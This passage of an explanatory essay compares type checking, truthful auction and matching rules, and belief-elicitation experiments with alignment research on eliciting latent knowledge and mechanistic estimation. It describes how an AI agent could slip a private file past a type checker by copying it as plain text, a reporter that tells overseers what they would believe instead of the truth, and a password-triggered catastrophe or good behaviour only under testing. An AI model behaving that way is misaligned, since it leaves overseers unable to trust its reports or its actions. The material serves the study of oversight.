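To use this method on a trained AI system, developers would first need a definition of failure that applies to a single run. A neural network's calculations are already exactly defined, but the definition allows every multiplication the network performs, including those that produce a lie. Developers can record all the numbers in a run, as Miri does, but nobody can say in general which recordings contain a lie. Narrower failures are easier to define. For example, an AI agent's action log can show whether it emailed a private file to a stranger.

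Developers would also need rules about small parts that guarantee something about the whole, like the rule for function calls. Such rules exist for simple numerical properties. Agarwal tested a fast, sound method built from them, but it was inconclusive about large regions even for a tiny network. Nobody knows a checkable property of single layers that would guarantee that a whole network is honest.

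Developers would also have to be able to recover from a rejection without too much work. A type checker usually points to a particular line, which the programmer can change. A developer whose network failed a check might have to train it again without knowing what to do differently. On the other hand, a developer could safely train a network to pass a sound check, because any network that passed would meet the criterion, even if training had found a strange way to do it.

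Finally, the Rust compiler stops code outside Vec's module from accessing its private fields, so a reviewer has to read only that module. A trained network has no comparable boundaries, since almost any part of it may affect any output. Developers could instead treat the whole network as unsafe code and prove properties of the ordinary software around it.

For instance, an agent might be allowed to act only by submitting programs in a language where text from private files has the type "private" and the email function accepts only "public" text. The checker would reject any program that emailed a private file, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But if the agent had read the file, it could write the contents into a new program as ordinary text, and the checker would accept that. Like the function that adds 2 to len, this program would follow every rule the checker enforces but break the condition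 the rules depend on. The designers would have to keep private files out of the agent's input, or label everything it writes after reading one as private.

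## Designing rules for people whose preferences are hidden

Economists who design auctions or school admissions can't inspect what participants want the way a type checker can inspect a whole program, so they look for rules under which nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences. Some alignment researchers have borrowed this idea, for example by designing debates between AI systems in which honesty is meant to be the winning strategy.

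A rule is truthful (incentive compatible) if nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The middle-report rule for placing a library is one simple example, and an auction that the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961 is another.

### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $10 to one bidder, and let *h* be the highest bid from anyone else.

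- If *h* is below $10, a bid of $10 wins and leaves a profit of 10 − *h*. Any other bid above *h* wins at the same price, and a bid below *h* gives up the profit.
- If *h* is above $10, a bid of $10 loses and costs nothing. Only a bid of at least *h* could win, and the bidder would pay more than the painting is worth to them.
- If *h* is exactly $10, the bidder makes no profit whether they win or lose.

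Bidding $10 is therefore never worse than any other bid, as these cases illustrate:

| Bid | Profit if *h* is $7 | Profit if *h* is $12 |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | $3 | $0 |
| $13 | $3 | −$2 |

If winners paid their own bids instead, a bid of $10 could never make a profit, so the bidder would have a reason to bid less.

The same argument works for any value, so the seller can know that the rule is truthful without knowing what anyone thinks the painting is worth. But the seller can't tell from the bids whether people are bidding truthfully, because any list of bids could be produced by everyone being honest or by everyone lying. A bid of $10, for example, might come from someone who values the painting at $10, or from someone who values it at $14 and wrongly thinks that a lower bid will save money.

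The proof also assumes that the seller follows the rule. If the two highest bids are $10 and $7, a dishonest seller could charge the winner $9.50 and claim that someone else had bid that much. A winner who sees only their own bid and the price would not notice.

### Myerson's lemma

Whether a rule is truthful depends on what people with every possible set of preferences would want to do. In 1981 Roger Myerson showed that, for a large class of rules, truthfulness is equivalent to a property that can be stated without mentioning preferences.

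*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) describes a setting in which each bidder has one private number, the value *v* of a unit of whatever is for sale. A bidder who receives an amount *x* and pays *p* gains *v* · *x* − *p*. According to Myerson's lemma, a way of allocating the goods can be paired with payments that make it truthful if and only if it is monotone, meaning that a bidder who raises their bid while all other bids stay the same never receives less.

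If a bid of zero costs nothing, the lemma also gives the payments. Someone who bids *b* pays

*p*(*b*) = ∫ *s* d*x*(*s*), taken from *s* = 0 to *s* = *b*

Under this formula, bidders pay, for each extra amount they receive, the lowest bid that would have secured it. Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks by bidding at least $2 per click, and 180 by bidding at least $5. An advertiser who bids $10 pays $2 each for the first 100 clicks and $5 each for the other 80, or $600 in total. An advertiser who values a click at $4 does best to bid $4, which brings 100 clicks and a profit of $200. Bidding $5 would bring 180 clicks but reduce the profit to $120. In the painting auction, a bidder whose strongest rival bids $7 wins only by bidding more than $7, so the formula gives a price of $7, the second-highest bid.

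To see why a truthful rule must be monotone, suppose a bidder would win the painting by bidding $6 but lose it by bidding $9. Let *p* be the payment after a bid of $6 and *q* the payment after a bid of $9. A bidder who values the painting at $6 must not gain by bidding $9, so 6 − *p* must be at least −*q*. A bidder who values it at $9 must not gain by bidding $6, so −*q* must be at least 9 − *p*. Together these conditions require 6 − *p* to be at least 9 − *p*, which is impossible whatever the payments are.

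An auditor can therefore look for violations by comparing bids with outcomes, without knowing what anyone wants. But the lemma assumes that each bidder cares only about what they receive and pay. Someone who also enjoys making a rival pay more might bid above their value in a second-price auction, even though the auction's allocation is monotone.

### Testing a rule from the outside

Monotonicity is a claim about every combination of bids. Milionis and Pires ask how many combinations someone must try to check it if they can run a rule but can't see how it works. This matters for advertising auctions, where the software that allocates the ads may be secret or too complicated to follow. They cite a case brought by the US Department of Justice in 2023 that included allegations of untruthful auctions.

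If each of *n* bidders can bid either low or high, there are 2^*n* combinations of bids, and the rule might violate monotonicity in only one place. Milionis and Pires show that finding a single violation can take about 2^*n* queries, or about a billion with 30 bidders, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers.

They therefore consider an easier task, which is to distinguish truthful rules from rules that are far from truthful. A rule is ε-far if making it truthful would require changing its results for at least a fraction ε of the bid combinations. For allocations, the test works like this:

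1. Pick a random combination of bids and a random bidder.
2. Run the rule with that bidder's bid low and then high, leaving the other bids alone.
3. Reject the rule if the bidder receives more with the low bid.
4. Otherwise, repeat.

This test never rejects a monotone rule, and it probably rejects one that is ε-far from monotone within about *n*/ε queries. For 30 bidders and an ε of 1%, that is about 3,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

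Milionis and Pires also prove that no test can do much better. The number of bidders matters because a rule can treat just one of them backwards, giving them the item only if they bid low, and treat everyone else properly. Such a rule is wrong for half of all combinations. But a tester that never rejects a truthful rule can reject this one only after seeing what happens when that bidder alone changes their bid. A set of *q* queries can include such comparisons for at most *q* − 1 bidders, so a tester that doesn't know which bidder to examine needs a number of queries proportional to *n*.

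A rule that passes the test may still treat someone very badly, because ε measures how often the rule is wrong, not how much people can gain by lying. One rule might overcharge a bidder by a million dollars in a single rare case, while another might be wrong in most cases but let people gain only a cent. Random combinations of bids may also look nothing like real ones. Milionis and Pires partly address this by letting the tester draw from the distribution of real bids, so that cases count in proportion to how often they occur. To do this, the tester may need samples of one person's bids while everyone else's stay the same, which could be hard to get.

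### What easy verification costs

A designer can avoid this search by using only rules whose text a computer can check, as programming languages do. The flowcharts that Brânzei and Procaccia studied for locating a library are an example, and they show how much a designer may have to give up under this restriction.

Suppose two residents live at kilometer 0 and one lives at kilometer 9.

| Rule | Site if everyone is honest | Total travel | Can the resident at 9 gain by lying? |
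|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the reports | 3 | 12 km | Yes |
| Median (middle) report | 0 | 9 km | No |
| Report of a randomly chosen resident | 0 with probability 2/3, otherwise 9 | 12 km on average | No |

If the resident at 9 reports 27 under the average rule, the library moves to 9 and total travel rises to 18 km, twice the minimum. The median always minimizes total travel.

However, a flowchart that finds the median by comparing two addresses at a time is enormous. With 101 residents, every path through it includes at least 50 comparisons, so it has at least 2^50 endpoints, or about a million billion. Brânzei and Procaccia prove that a checker may have to inspect every endpoint, because even if all the others are harmless, the last one could return an average that someone can manipulate.

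A small flowchart with no random choices gives a worse rule, because it always has a short path on which the result depends on only a few residents' reports. Suppose that in a town of 1,000, only 40 reports matter on some path. If those 40 people live almost exactly at kilometer 0 and the other 960 live at kilometer 1, the library goes near 0. Total travel is then about 960 km, compared with 40 km if the library were at 1. The number of reports that matter on the shortest path grows only like log *n*, so the loss is of order *n*/log *n*.

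Random choices remove most of this loss. With *n* residents, building the library at a randomly chosen resident's address gives an average total distance of at most 2 − 2/*n* times the minimum. For three residents, that is 4/3, the ratio of 12 km to 9 km in the table. More elaborate flowcharts of manageable size get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any small ε, and nobody can gain by lying even if they know how the random choices will turn out. But the town draws only once and may be unlucky, and residents now have to trust that the draw was fair.

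How much the town gives up also depends on its goal. If it wants to minimize the longest trip anyone makes, no truthful rule of any size can guarantee better than twice the minimum. Always building at the first resident's address achieves that guarantee with a flowchart that has a single endpoint.

### A truthful rule that produced false reports

These results apply to people who understand the rule and act in their own interest. To test whether real people report their preferences truthfully, economists must already know those preferences, so they run experiments in which they assign preferences to the participants.

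One experiment tested the binarized scoring rule, a popular way to pay people for reporting how likely they think something is. Suppose someone reports a probability *q* that a hidden urn is red. They win $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn is red, and 1 − *q*² if it is blue. If they really believe that the probability of red is *p*, their overall chance of winning is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

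The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should therefore report what they believe, whether or not they like taking risks.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told each participant the probability that a computer would select the red urn, such as 8 in 10, and then asked how likely red was. They did this ten times, with various probabilities. All participants learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. The groups of about 60 people differed in what else they saw.

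| What participants saw | False reports overall | When red had a 50% chance | When red had another chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for each possible report, if red and if blue | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined the two chances | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No numbers about winning | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Only 15% of the people who saw the chances without a calculator reported the right probability all ten times, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers. Another group started with no numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

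When the chances of winning were displayed, many false reports moved toward 50%. If the probability of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% gives 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks attractive. Some participants also noticed that reporting 50% guarantees a 75% chance whichever urn the computer selects. The calculator reduced the errors, which suggests that some people had trouble combining the two chances. Others may have wanted insurance against the less likely urn, since a small lie barely reduced their overall chance of winning.

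Danz and colleagues argue that a method for eliciting beliefs should also be incentive compatible in practice. They propose two modest conditions, both of which the scoring rule failed: telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the payoffs should pick the one that theory predicts.

The errors can also change a study's conclusions. Earlier research found that men were more overconfident than women, and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete in a tournament. When Danz and colleagues repeated the study with the scoring rule, they found the same gap in confidence if they withheld the numbers, but no gap if participants saw them.

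### Did the result hold up?

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyzed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias toward 50%. This supports the original analysis but doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025) registered a new experiment in *Replication*, hoping to recruit 140 people at a conference. Only eight took part, and the registry entry lists no results.

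*Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, by Healy and Kagel, two economists at Ohio State University, poses the largest challenge. They asked people simple questions with known answers, such as the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar where 12 of the 20 marbles are red. They compared several ways of paying for the answers, including a linear rule that is not truthful. The table shows how often people answering alone gave a wrong probability.

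| Payment method | Jar (60%) | Fair coin (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binarized scoring rule, with numbers | 3.4% | 15.2% |
| Price list, with numbers | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| No numbers about winning | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Linear rule, with numbers | 10.2% | 20.3% |

The error rate for the jar is far below the 52.8% that Danz and colleagues found for probabilities other than 50%. Healy and Kagel also had people answer in pairs, and the pairs' chat messages gave some evidence of what they really believed. Few pairs discussed lying to improve their chances. According to the abstract of Healy's talk on this work for the University of Queensland, participants often had no precise belief to report, although the usual definition of a truthful rule assumes they do.

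Under the linear rule, someone who reports a probability *q* has a chance *q* of winning if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. For the jar, an honest report of 60% wins 52% of the time, while a report of 100% wins 60% of the time. Almost 90% of people still reported 60%. Brânzei and Procaccia had wondered whether people would be honest under an untruthful rule if told it was truthful. Here most people were honest without being told anything about which report was best. Honest answers are therefore weak evidence that a rule is incentive compatible, since people may prefer not to lie or may not have noticed that lying would improve their chances.

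Healy and Kagel ask readers not to conclude that the Pittsburgh result fails to replicate, because their experiment differed in many ways. One difference is that people typed their answers, whereas the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider. Healy suggests in his course slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, that the slider may have made answers less exact and that the changing numbers on the screen may have distracted people. He also writes that he can't get people to lie. Together, the experiments suggest that how researchers display a truthful rule can matter more than its incentives, but they don't show that explaining incentives generally makes people less honest.

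*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews many experiments and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports. The research blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which payment rules designed to reward truthful answers did not always produce better data online than simply asking people.

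Healy and Kagel recommend the price list, partly because its proof assumes less about people. In row 60 of the list, for example, someone chooses between winning $8 if the urn is red and winning $8 with a 60% chance. A person who thinks red has a 70% chance should choose the urn until row 70 and the stated chance after that. The experimenter then picks one row at random and carries out the person's choice. A false report gives the person the worse option in some rows, so honesty is best for anyone who prefers the better option in each row. The binarized scoring rule also requires people to combine the chances for red and blue correctly, and many people in Pittsburgh seem to have failed to do this.

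### Matching doctors with hospitals

The prize in these experiments was $8, but some truthful rules affect people's careers. In the 1940s, American hospitals competed for new doctors by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes two years before students graduated. Since 1952, a central clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program, has assigned most new doctors to hospitals. Students and hospitals rank each other, and an algorithm uses the rankings to match them.

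The main criterion for a good assignment is stability. An assignment is stable if no student and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. Otherwise, such a pair would have a reason to ignore the clearinghouse and make a private deal. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published an algorithm, deferred acceptance, that always finds a stable assignment when students apply individually:

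1. Each student applies to their first choice.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of jobs it has, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to their next choice. Hospitals can now drop students they had kept earlier.
4. The process ends when no rejected student has anywhere left to apply.

If a student prefers a different hospital to the one they got, they must already have applied there and been turned down. That hospital filled its jobs with people it liked better, and it only replaced them with people it liked even more, so it has no reason to take the student in place of one of them.

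This version of the algorithm is also truthful for students, but not for hospitals. The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no rule that always gives stable assignments is truthful for everyone.

Even so, students don't always rank their options honestly. *The mechanism is truthful, why aren't you?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries and finds that a substantial share of participants misreport their preferences under deferred acceptance. Misreporting is more common among people with lower cognitive ability and those who expect stronger competition.

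Researchers can rarely prove that a student's ranking is false, because only the student knows what they want. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* studies a case in which the honest answer is obvious. Applicants to psychology graduate programs in Israel could rank a place with funding separately from the same place without it. Many ranked the unfunded place higher, even though the money came with no conditions.

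### When couples apply together

Deferred acceptance may fail when two doctors in a couple want jobs near each other. By the 1970s, many couples were avoiding the clearinghouse and making their own arrangements. In the 1980s the clearinghouse began to let couples rank pairs of jobs, but a stable assignment may not exist when they do.

Suppose two hospitals, City and Lake, have one job each. Ann and Bob are a couple who will accept only City for Ann and Lake for Bob. Cal is single and prefers City to Lake, but would take either. City prefers Ann to Cal, and Lake prefers Cal to Bob. Every possible assignment is unstable:

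| Assignment | Who would make a private deal |
|---|---|
| Ann at City, Bob at Lake | Cal and Lake, because Cal has no job and Lake prefers Cal to Bob |
| Cal at City | The couple and both hospitals, because City prefers Ann and Lake has nobody |
| Cal at Lake | Cal and City, because Cal prefers City and City has nobody |
| Nobody gets a job | Cal and either hospital |

In 1990 Eytan Ronn proved that deciding whether a stable assignment exists in a market with couples is NP-complete. No known algorithm can do this efficiently in every case. But a computer can easily check whether a given assignment is stable by looking for students, couples and hospitals that would rather match with each other than keep their assignments.

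In 1995 the clearinghouse asked Roth to design a new algorithm, and he built it with Elliott Peranson, whose company ran the match. It starts by placing single applicants much as deferred acceptance does, then adds the couples one at a time. If a new applicant takes someone's job, the person who lost it applies to their next choice. If that person belongs to a couple, their partner may have to give up a job too. The algorithm then checks whether anyone it placed earlier would prefer that job, and repairs the match if so. These repairs could continue forever, so the program also checks for loops.

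Roth and Peranson had no proof that their algorithm would find a stable assignment, so they tested it on rankings from earlier years. It found one every time. The clearinghouse has used the algorithm since 1998 and now fills about 40,000 jobs a year.

With couples in the match, the algorithm no longer guarantees that even students do best by ranking truthfully, so the designers also tested how much students could gain by lying. They removed the lower choices from students' lists and ran the match again. At most about one student in a thousand could have gained. The designers attributed this partly to the short lists. Students can rank only the hospitals that interviewed them, so few have more than one possible stable outcome. But the tests assumed that the submitted rankings were the students' true preferences, and nobody could check that assumption.

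Later theorems explain part of this success. In 2013 Fuhito Kojima, Parag Pathak and Roth showed that a large random market almost certainly has a stable assignment if the number of couples grows much more slowly than the market. Itai Ashlagi, Mark Braverman and Avinatan Hassidim showed in 2014 that if couples remain a fixed share of the market, the chance that no stable assignment exists does not shrink to zero as the market grows. In the mid-1990s, about 4% of applicants to the medical match were in couples, and the share has not fallen toward zero since. The theorems therefore make the algorithm's record less surprising, but they don't guarantee that it will find a stable assignment next year.

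### The economist as engineer

Roth drew a general lesson from this work in a 2002 essay, *The Economist as Engineer*, which compared market design to building a suspension bridge. A simple theory, in which gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid, explains why the bridge can stand. The engineer also has to deal with wind, soil and metal that weakens over time. No theorem covers many of the questions these raise, so the engineer must answer them with models and calculations. Roth thought economists should likewise treat experiments and computer simulations as normal parts of design.

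In the medical match, the theory for single applicants gave the designers a goal and a starting point. They then found by computation that they could usually reach this goal in a market with couples, which the theory didn't cover. If they had accepted only algorithms with a proof of success, they would have had none to offer couples.

Roth also wanted evidence that stability was the right goal. He studied several regions of Britain that had set up clearinghouses to stop the same race to make early offers, but with different algorithms. The stable clearinghouses in Edinburgh and Cardiff survived, while unstable ones in Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield collapsed as students and hospitals made deals in advance. Two other unstable schemes, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, survived. These markets were very small, and social pressure may have discouraged private deals.

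The regions differed in other ways too, so Roth and Kagel recreated the problem in a laboratory. Participants first made early offers in a market with no clearinghouse. Early offers gradually declined when the experimenters introduced the Edinburgh algorithm, but not when they introduced the Newcastle algorithm. The laboratory market was tiny, but only the algorithm differed between the groups, which makes it more likely that stability also mattered in Britain.

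However, stability doesn't cover everything participants care about. In 2002 several young doctors sued the clearinghouse and many hospitals, arguing that the match helped keep salaries low. A low salary doesn't make an assignment unstable if no hospital that would pay more wants to hire the doctor. The courts never decided whether the doctors were right about the match, because in 2004 Congress passed a law that protected it from antitrust claims.

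## Replacing a target nobody can observe with one that can be measured

People who oversee AI systems can't see what a system knows, just as the organizers of the medical match can't see what doctors really want. Two research programs set out to get honest answers from AI systems even when nobody can check the answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, began by asking how to make an AI report what it knows. It now mostly studies how to predict a neural network's average output. The other program trains AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Both have moved toward questions that people can settle by proof or measurement.

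### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. The AI then picks the plan whose predicted video people would like best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor can get the video right only by taking the photograph into account, so in some sense it has the information that the diamond is gone.

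Developers could add a reporter, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. They could train it on cases that people understand and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases. But this training might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

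| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two cases, and the reporters give the same answers in those. If people sometimes make labeling mistakes, the human simulator even scores better in training, because it copies them.

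Christiano and colleagues count only clear failures, in which the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. They have no test for this knowledge that works for every network. The best sign of it is that the AI correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

Christiano had tried to define something similar in a 2019 essay, *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it knows everything that the computations it oversees know. Someone who had heard the overseer's opinion would learn nothing more from a computation's beliefs, under any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to that computation. The definition doesn't require finding the one correct way to attribute beliefs, but someone still has to judge which ways are reasonable.

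### Looking for one case where a design fails

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a method for training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible AI for which that method could produce a bad reporter. The builder must then show that the breaker's case is implausible or propose another method.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
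|---|---|
| Train the reporter on cases that people understand | The human simulator |
| Have a trusted person secretly tamper with the camera, and use that person's labels | A reporter that simulates someone who checks for every trick a person could think of |
| Use AI assistants to teach people more about the world first | The predictor may learn facts that take far more computing power to explain than to learn |
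| Have people adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the video | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |

The assistants in the third proposal could include AI systems trained by debate. Christiano and colleagues assume that such training works as well as anyone could hope, and conclude that it still doesn't solve the problem.

Christiano defended this focus on worst cases in another essay, *My research methodology* (2021), and the report on latent knowledge gives similar reasons. A method that works on today's AI may stop working soon after AI systems can outsmart people, with little warning and too little time to find another. Researchers can also reject an idea on paper much faster than they can run an experiment.

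The drawback is that any imaginable failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. Christiano and colleagues argue that both reporters fit the data equally well and that it isn't obvious which one training would find, but they don't show that training would produce the human simulator. A breaker has only a plausible story about what a network might learn, whereas Soares and colleagues had an exact utility function and could calculate what their agents would do with a shutdown button.

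The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave $70,000 to eight of them. By the end it had awarded $274,000. The prizes were for promising ideas rather than a solution, and *ELK prize results* acknowledges that the judging involved many "fuzzy judgment calls".

One group of entries tried to use pairs of situations that look identical on video, such as a safe diamond and a stolen one with a photograph in its place. The human simulator must give the same answer to both, so the developers would reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant hidden fact, such as the temperature of a wire.

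### From honest answers to explanations

ARC then looked for a way to detect the theft without translating the information inside the predictor into words. Normally the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a diamond is in front of it. With the photograph in place, it predicts the same picture for a different reason. A program that had an explanation of the normal cases could check whether that explanation also covered a new case, and raise an alarm if it didn't. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

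This version drops the requirement that the AI and its overseers share any concepts, but it no longer answers the question about the diamond. An alarm means only that something unusual produced the picture, and the cause might be harmless.

It also requires a definition of an explanation that a computer can use. A proof would qualify, but people can prove very little about large networks. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied the weaker arguments that mathematicians use to guess what is true. In these arguments, mathematicians first assume that two things are unrelated, then revise their estimate when someone points out a connection.

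For example, about 1 in 13.8 numbers near a million is prime. If the primality of *n* were unrelated to that of *n* + 2, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But nearly all primes are odd, and if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2. This doubles the estimate to 1.05%. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79%, and the arguments for 5, 7 and larger primes bring it to about 0.69%, which is close to what people find when they count. None of these arguments is a proof, but together they improve the estimate.

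Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a heuristic estimator, a program that uses a list of arguments to make a sensible estimate of a given quantity. They listed properties it should have and found that no existing candidate had them all.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also needed grounds for thinking that explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that extreme coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for instance, he would expect someone to be able to explain why. In 2025 Neyman proposed an exact version of this idea in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

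The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn strings of bits into strings of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. Let *C* be such a circuit on strings of 3*n* bits. *C* has property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time algorithm *V*, which reads a circuit *C* and an advice string π, meets two conditions:

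1. For every *C* with property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such π.

To see why property P would be a coincidence, take *n* = 10. About a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 10^(−445).

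Some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The advice for this circuit could be a note that each of the last *n* bits passes through a single flip and nothing else. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P, however complicated, has short advice that *V* accepts.

*V* only has to reject most random circuits, so it may accept some that lack property P. If it had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is because anyone can turn a logical formula into a circuit that flips its last *n* bits unless its first *n* bits satisfy the formula. This circuit has property P exactly when the formula has no solution. The advice would therefore be a short proof that no solution exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such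 proofs always exist.

An earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that output 1 for every input, was too easy to satisfy because a verifier could do well without any advice by trying a few random inputs. Neyman's final version prevents this because a random circuit breaks property P on only about one in 2^*n* of the relevant inputs. When *n* is 100, random tests would almost never find such an input.

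As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or disproof of the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. ARC still hopes to find an algorithm that probably meets the two conditions. It also accepts that a disproof could make it lose confidence in its approach and change direction.

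Even a proof of the conjecture would leave a large gap, because the conjecture does not provide a way to find the advice, and a trained network is not a reversible circuit. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) addresses a small part of this gap by proposing random neural networks as another setting for the conjecture.

### A rare event that sampling misses

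In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical goal. Suppose a catastrophe detector, perhaps built from other AI models, labels each output of an AI as catastrophic or not. Developers want to know how often the AI would produce a catastrophic output, and then to train it until that rate is acceptably low. The usual method is to run the AI on many random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example where counting fails. An output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore

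10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18)

We would need about 10^18 random inputs to expect to see one catastrophe, which would take about 32 years at a billion inputs per second. But someone who knew how the three conditions combine could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If the same secret password triggered all three, a catastrophe would happen once in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as estimated. An estimator that must handle deception therefore needs explanations that reveal such connections.

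### Matching sampling at equal cost

ARC's general claim is the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network with parameters θ, a random input *x* and a second input *c*, called the context. The principle states that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every θ a short explanation π, such that the estimator can use π to predict the network's average output over *x*. For every error tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

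1. It takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic.

The second requirement is to match the accuracy that sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs. An earlier version had no context, so the explanation could contain the answer. With a huge number of contexts, a short explanation can't list all the answers.

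ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the idea as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose there is reason to predict that a network's average output is 0, but the network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 results but still predicts 0 for all other inputs until an explanation justifies a change. This is meant to catch an AI that behaves well only when people are testing it.

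The lack of a definition for "mechanistic" matters because ordinary sampling meets the other two requirements, so the principle would be trivial without this one. ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to use the principle as a guide. The definition matters less when a new method is clearly more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, because anyone can measure the improvement.

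### What ARC had achieved by December 2026

The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The paper is about untrained MLPs with random weights.

The method calculates how the values in each layer are distributed without running any input through the network. For example, suppose a unit replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers alone. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 100 random samples would typically give an error of about 0.06. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to a bell curve.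 The method calculates the averages, the correlations and the most important departures from a bell curve, one layer at a time.

For networks of width *n* and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers only units that calculate polynomials, but the experiments used the more common unit from the example above. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

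The method did even better on rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it used about as much arithmetic as *N* random samples and sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events with a chance of only 1/(100*N*). If *N* is a million, such an event has a one in 100 million chance, and sampling would have only a 1% chance of producing it even once. However, the method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimized it for real chips.

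*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. None of these problems involve anything learned. Training can create the kinds of departure from a bell curve that the method ignores, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have to find them and pass them to the estimator as advice. Leading language models have many billions of parameters, but even for a trained model with only 432, described in ARC's *AlgZoo*, matching the performance of sampling would be a major breakthrough.

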